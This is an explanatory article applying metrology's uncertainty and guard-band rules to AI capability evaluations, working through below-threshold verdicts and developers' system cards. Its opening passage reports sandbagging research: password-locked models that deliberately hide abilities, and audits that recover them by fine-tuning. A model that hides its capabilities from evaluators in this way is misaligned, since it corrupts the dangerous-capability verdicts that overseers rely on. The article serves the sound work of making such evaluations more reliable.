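Hidden abilities may also be easier to recover when researchers have put them there on purpose, just as an added pesticide may be easier to extract than one already in the food. Greenblatt and colleagues list this among their limitations. In their small experiment, recovery depended on how the ability came to be hidden. Models that had learned to hide it from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later.

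Password-locked models also test only one part of elicitation. The password score measures what the model can do with the right prompt and excludes any gains from better tools or a larger token budget. An elicitation method could therefore recover 100% of the password score and still fall far short of Y(B).

A higher score after elicitation does not prove that a model was hiding an ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that fine-tuning restored full performance in every model that hid an ability, but sometimes also improved models that hid nothing. If B allows fine-tuning, both kinds of improvement count towards Y(B).

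### Can testers correct the shortfall?

Eurachem's test requires the same correction to work for every kind of sample, and AI scores mostly fail it. Using Claude Code raised one model's CORE-Bench score by 36 points and lowered another's by 9. Larger token budgets added about 12 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on another.

Adding the average change to CORE-Bench scores would achieve little. The four changes average 14 points, with a standard deviation of 18 points. If testers added 14 points to a fifth model's CORE-Agent score to predict its Claude Code score, the standard uncertainty of the prediction would be 18 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 20 points. Without the correction, the root-mean-square error for the four models is 21 points. Some of this variation is sampling error, but four models are too few to determine how much.

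A correction specific to one benchmark and one pair of budgets can work better. For Humanity's Last Exam, if the spread of 10.4 points is a standard deviation, the same calculation gives 11 points with an average correction and 15 without. But the six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and AISI finds that newer models generally gain more from larger budgets, so a correction based on older models would tend to be too small for a new one.

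Knowing the cause of the shortfall would also help, and the cause is sometimes clear. When a model refuses to answer or runs out of tokens, testers can usually fix the setup and retest, which fits Eurachem's advice to eliminate a bias before trying to correct it. Scaffold effects are harder to explain. The CORE-Bench team did not know why Opus 4.5 improved so much, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hinder more capable models.

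AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, but lists this as an open question. For now, the most reliable correction is to retest the same model on the same tasks and report the new score with its setup and budget. This removes g, the measured part of the shortfall. The rest, h, has a known sign if the retest stays within B and avoids overfitting, but nobody has measured its size. Testers who want an upper limit on the model's ability still have to assume a bound or a distribution for h.

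## A below-threshold verdict worked through under each scheme

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. If the threshold is 55% and a model scores 54%, its true ability could easily be above the threshold, especially if the testers didn't elicit its full ability. Manufacturers face the same difficulty when a part measures just within its specification, and metrologists have written decision rules for such cases.

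### Guard bands

JCGM 106, a 2012 companion to the Guide, sets out the main rules. Under *simple acceptance*, an inspector accepts any item whose measured value is within the limit. When the measured value is right at the limit, accepting the item is wrong about half the time. Inspectors who use the rule therefore usually require a small uncertainty. In one example from legal metrology, the expanded uncertainty can be at most a third of the permitted error.

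*Guarded acceptance* is stricter. The inspector moves the acceptance limit, A, inside the specified limit, T, by a *guard band* of width w:

A = T − w.

A common choice is w = U = 2u, where u is the standard uncertainty of the measured value y. For an upper limit T, this means accepting an item only if the upper end of its uncertainty interval, y + U, is no higher than T. If the errors are normally distributed, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit.

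*Guarded rejection* instead moves the acceptance limit outwards, for cases where a wrong rejection would be serious. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or more.

The engineering standard ISO 14253-1 originally used a guard band of 2u. Its third edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), confirmed in 2023, changed the default to a conformance probability of 95%. For a single upper limit T, this probability is Φ((T − y)/u), so 95% requires a guard band of 1.65u. The factor is smaller than 2 because the true value can violate the specification on only one side.

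*Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), which reprints the ISO text, also states that uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying conformity or nonconformity". A supplier has to show that a part is inside the limit by a margin, and a customer who rejects it has to show that it is outside by a margin. If the part falls in the *uncertainty zone* in between, neither can prove their case. By the same principle, a developer who declares a model below a threshold should bear the uncertainty of the test.

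A guard band is not meant to absorb a known bias. JCGM 106 assumes that "corrections have been applied to account for all recognized significant systematic effects".

### An invented example

In this invented example, the threshold is 55% and a model solves 80 of 200 tasks, or 40%. A separate study retested similar models with a stronger setup and found an average shortfall of 10 points. Because shortfalls differ between models, the testers give this figure a standard uncertainty of 3 points.

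If the tasks are independent, the standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.40 × 0.60/200), or 3.46 points. Then

u_c = √(3.46² + 3²) = 4.6 points,

and k·u_c is 9.2 points with k = 2. Each scheme adds a different amount to the score of 40%:

| Scheme | Amount added (points) | Upper limit | Below 55%? | Chance of passing a model whose true score is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall ignored | 2 × 3.46 = 6.9 | 46.9% | Yes | 75% |
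| RSSU | √(9.2² + 10²) = 13.6 | 53.6% | Yes | 22% |
| Rectangular | 2√(4.6² + 10²/3) = 14.7 | 54.7% | Yes | 15% |
| Ue, for 95% coverage | 10 + 1.645 × 4.6 = 17.5 | 57.5% | No | 5% |
| Correction, SUMU, SUMUMax | 10 + 9.2 = 19.2 | 59.2% | No | 2.3% |
| RSSuc | 2√(4.6² + 10²) = 22.0 | 62.0% | No | 0.4% |

The first row leaves out both the shortfall and its uncertainty. The last column applies the coverage formula to a model exactly at the threshold, assuming that shortfalls vary between models with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 3.

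The first three schemes pass the model and the others do not. The corrected score is 50%, so the probability that the true score exceeds the threshold is

1 − Φ((55 − 50)/4.6) = 14%.

Assuming the testers knew little about the model's ability before the test, the conformance probability is 86%, well short of ISO's 95%. A developer using RSSU or the rectangular treatment would still report that the model is below the threshold after accounting for uncertainty.

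Correction, SUMU and SUMUMax give the same upper limit, but their lower limits are 40.8%, 40.0% and 20.8% respectively. With a single upper threshold, the lower limit does not affect the decision. The main objection to SUMUMax, that its extra width makes factories reject good parts, therefore does not apply here.

Under ISO's default rule, the testers could declare the model below the threshold if its corrected score were under about 47.5%, and above the threshold if it were over about 62.5%. A corrected score of 50% is in the uncertainty zone between these limits, so the testers can't pass the model, but they haven't shown that it exceeds the threshold either.

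### The same example with a one-sided factor

Since only the upper limit matters, the testers could use the one-sided 95% factor of 1.645 instead of 2. This reduces k·u_c to 7.5 points:

| Scheme | Amount added (points) | Upper limit | Below 55%? | Chance of passing a model whose true score is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall ignored | 1.645 × 3.46 = 5.7 | 45.7% | Yes | 83% |
| Rectangular | 1.645√(4.6² + 10²/3) = 12.1 | 52.1% | Yes | 32% |
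| RSSU | √(7.5² + 10²) = 12.5 | 52.5% | Yes | 29% |
| Correction, SUMU, SUMUMax | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 | 57.5% | No | 5% |
| RSSuc | 1.645√(4.6² + 10²) = 18.1 | 58.1% | No | 3.9% |

Every verdict stays the same. The table omits Ue because it is already almost exactly the one-sided 95% limit for this shortfall and stays at 57.5%. The two lenient schemes become more lenient, and each now passes a model at the threshold about 30% of the time instead of the 5% the testers intended.

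As with the two-sided factor, 1.645 is too small if the uncertainty comes from only a few measurements. In JCGM's example, a laboratory screens animals for the steroid nandrolone and estimates its standard deviation from ten samples, so the factor is 1.83. Testers who based their uncertainty on ten retests would need a similar increase.

With correction and k = 2, the model would pass only if it solved at most 71 of the 200 tasks, instead of 80. With the one-sided factor, it could solve up to 75.

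A more precise test might also change the verdict. If the score and the estimated shortfall stayed the same, passing with k = 2 would require u_c to be 2.5 points or less. Using 800 tasks instead of 200 would reduce u_c only to 3.5 points, because the uncertainty of the shortfall would still be 3 points. Halving that uncertainty as well would reduce u_c to 2.3 points and the upper limit to 54.6%, just low enough to pass.

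### Scores near 0% or 100%

The calculation works reasonably well for a score of 40% but is unreliable near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of the 200 tasks, the sampling formula gives a standard uncertainty of zero. But a model that can solve 1.5% of such tasks will fail all 200 about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 1.5%, before any allowance for under-elicitation.

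A fixed shortfall in points also stops making sense near 100%, because a model that scores 95% cannot be 10 points better than its score. JCGM warns that a normal distribution close to a physical limit assigns probability to impossible values, and suggests cutting the distribution off at the limit or choosing one that covers only possible values.

Testers could instead express the shortfall as a change in the odds of success. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the same factor raises 95% to 96.6% and 4% to 5.9%. However, the factor may vary with ability, and it leaves odds of zero at zero. If a score of zero comes from refusals, as it did for gpt-oss, only a retest can help.

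### Correlated tasks and repeated tasks

Benchmarks often contain related tasks, such as several questions about the same piece of software. A model that fails one will probably fail the others, so 200 such tasks provide less information than 200 independent ones. If the tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sampling variance increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

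If the tasks form 40 groups of five with a within-group correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The sampling uncertainty rises from 3.5 to 6.0 points and u_c from 4.6 to 6.7 points. With k = 2, the corrected upper limit becomes 63.4%, and the chance that the true score exceeds the threshold rises from 14% to 23%. The upper limit is now 56.7% under RSSU and 57.7% under the rectangular treatment, so the model no longer passes under either. It passes only if the shortfall is ignored, which gives an upper limit of 52.0%. A developer who overlooked the correlation could therefore get a different verdict from the same scheme.

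A different kind of correlation arises if the testers retest the same model on the same tasks. Bošnjaković and colleagues describe a similar case in which one temperature error affects both the vacuum gauge and the reference gauge. Part of that error cancels when the laboratory subtracts one reading from the other. Ignoring this cancellation makes the standard uncertainty of the difference about 25% too large.

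Suppose that on the retest the model solves 29 tasks it had previously failed and fails 9 it had previously solved. The measured shortfall is again 10 points with a standard uncertainty of 3. But adding it to the original 40% gives the retest score of 50%, whose sampling uncertainty is 3.5 points. The figure of 4.6 points is too large because it was calculated as if the original score and the shortfall were independent. The correct upper limit is 57.1% with k = 2 and 55.8% with the one-sided factor. Both are still above the threshold, but because the model itself was retested, the result no longer depends on whether other models' shortfalls apply to it.

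### A retest that also falls short

If the stronger setup falls short by a further h points, the expected true score is 50 + h. The chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 14% to 33% when h is 3 points, and to 50% when h is 5 points. Testers who can defend an upper bound on h can add it to the corrected limit, so a bound of 4 points would raise the limit from 59.2% to 63.2%.

The RSSuc limit of 62.0% is 2.8 points above the corrected one, which appears to offer some protection. But this margin depends on the size of the measured shortfall, not on h. If the measured shortfall were 3 points instead of 10, the RSSuc limit would be 1.2 points below the corrected one.

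The standard uncertainty of 3 points may also be too small. The retests on Humanity's Last Exam with larger token budgets implied about 11 points for predicting a new model's shortfall. Using that figure raises u_c to 11.5 points and the corrected upper limit to 73%.

Further under-elicitation weakens only a below-threshold verdict. If a model's lower limit is already above the threshold, a better setup can only strengthen the conclusion.

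### What developers do about the gap

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for one cause of low scores and describes the others in words. The company tried several prompts and scaffolds where relevant, but warns that its "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". More prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal greater capabilities.

The correction is for refusals. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to obtain what it calls "a conservative upper bound on performance". It applies this to four biology tests for its "High" capability level:

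| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The correction adds almost 27 points to the score on the tacit-knowledge test, which changes the verdict. It assumes the largest error that refusals could cause, much like the worst-case bound on a bias. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model for OpenAI, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. That method would give about 86% on the tacit-knowledge test, which is also above the threshold. Neither method accounts for a weak scaffold or a small token budget, so the adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals.

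OpenAI compares these scores directly with the thresholds, which amounts to simple acceptance after a partial correction. A guard band could change the verdict for the test on published protocols. If its 108 questions are independent, the adjusted score has a standard uncertainty of about 4.8 points. The upper limit is then 55.0% with k = 2, just above the threshold, and 53.3% with the one-sided factor, just below it. This result did not affect the overall decision, because OpenAI treated the model as High based on the other three tests.

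Below-threshold results did matter for the "Critical" level in biology. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many of the relevant tasks, so it also used a "helpful-only" version, which removes this cause of low scores instead of correcting for it. All four test results were below their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards.

The result closest to its threshold came from a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their contents. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measured values, and the threshold was 0.600. If the 1,100 test sequences are independent, the standard uncertainty is roughly 0.02. The result therefore stays below the threshold with a guard band for sampling error, but less than 0.03 remains to cover any under-elicitation.

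OpenAI also found the model to be below its High level for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests behind this verdict, the model had to find 41 real bugs in research experiments. It scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 bugs. With so few tasks, two standard uncertainties are about 13 points, so a guarded verdict on this test would need a threshold of at least 91%, again before any allowance for under-elicitation.

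Verdicts with no stated margin may still be cautious enough, because a developer can set the threshold well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative" and says the ones for the three newest Critical tests were difficult to set. But unless a developer states how much of the gap between the threshold and the danger level is meant to cover under-elicitation, outsiders cannot tell whether it is enough.

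Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison between models. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had already released. A shortfall common to both models cancels out in such a comparison, but the CORE-Bench retests suggest that shortfalls can differ greatly even between models from the same developer.

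Outside critics have questioned how Anthropic handles elicitation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes Anthropic's statement that its scores "are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". The critique assumes that weaker elicitation by Anthropic accounts for the difference, and calls for an explanation from the company. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an experimental scaffold helped Claude Opus 4.6 speed up a program 427-fold, against a threshold of 100-fold for that task. If a result like this counts towards the verdict, the choice of scaffold can matter more than any guard band for sampling error.

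Britain's AISI, a government tester, also described the gap in words, reporting that Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit. To calculate an upper limit, readers would need a figure for the remaining shortfall.
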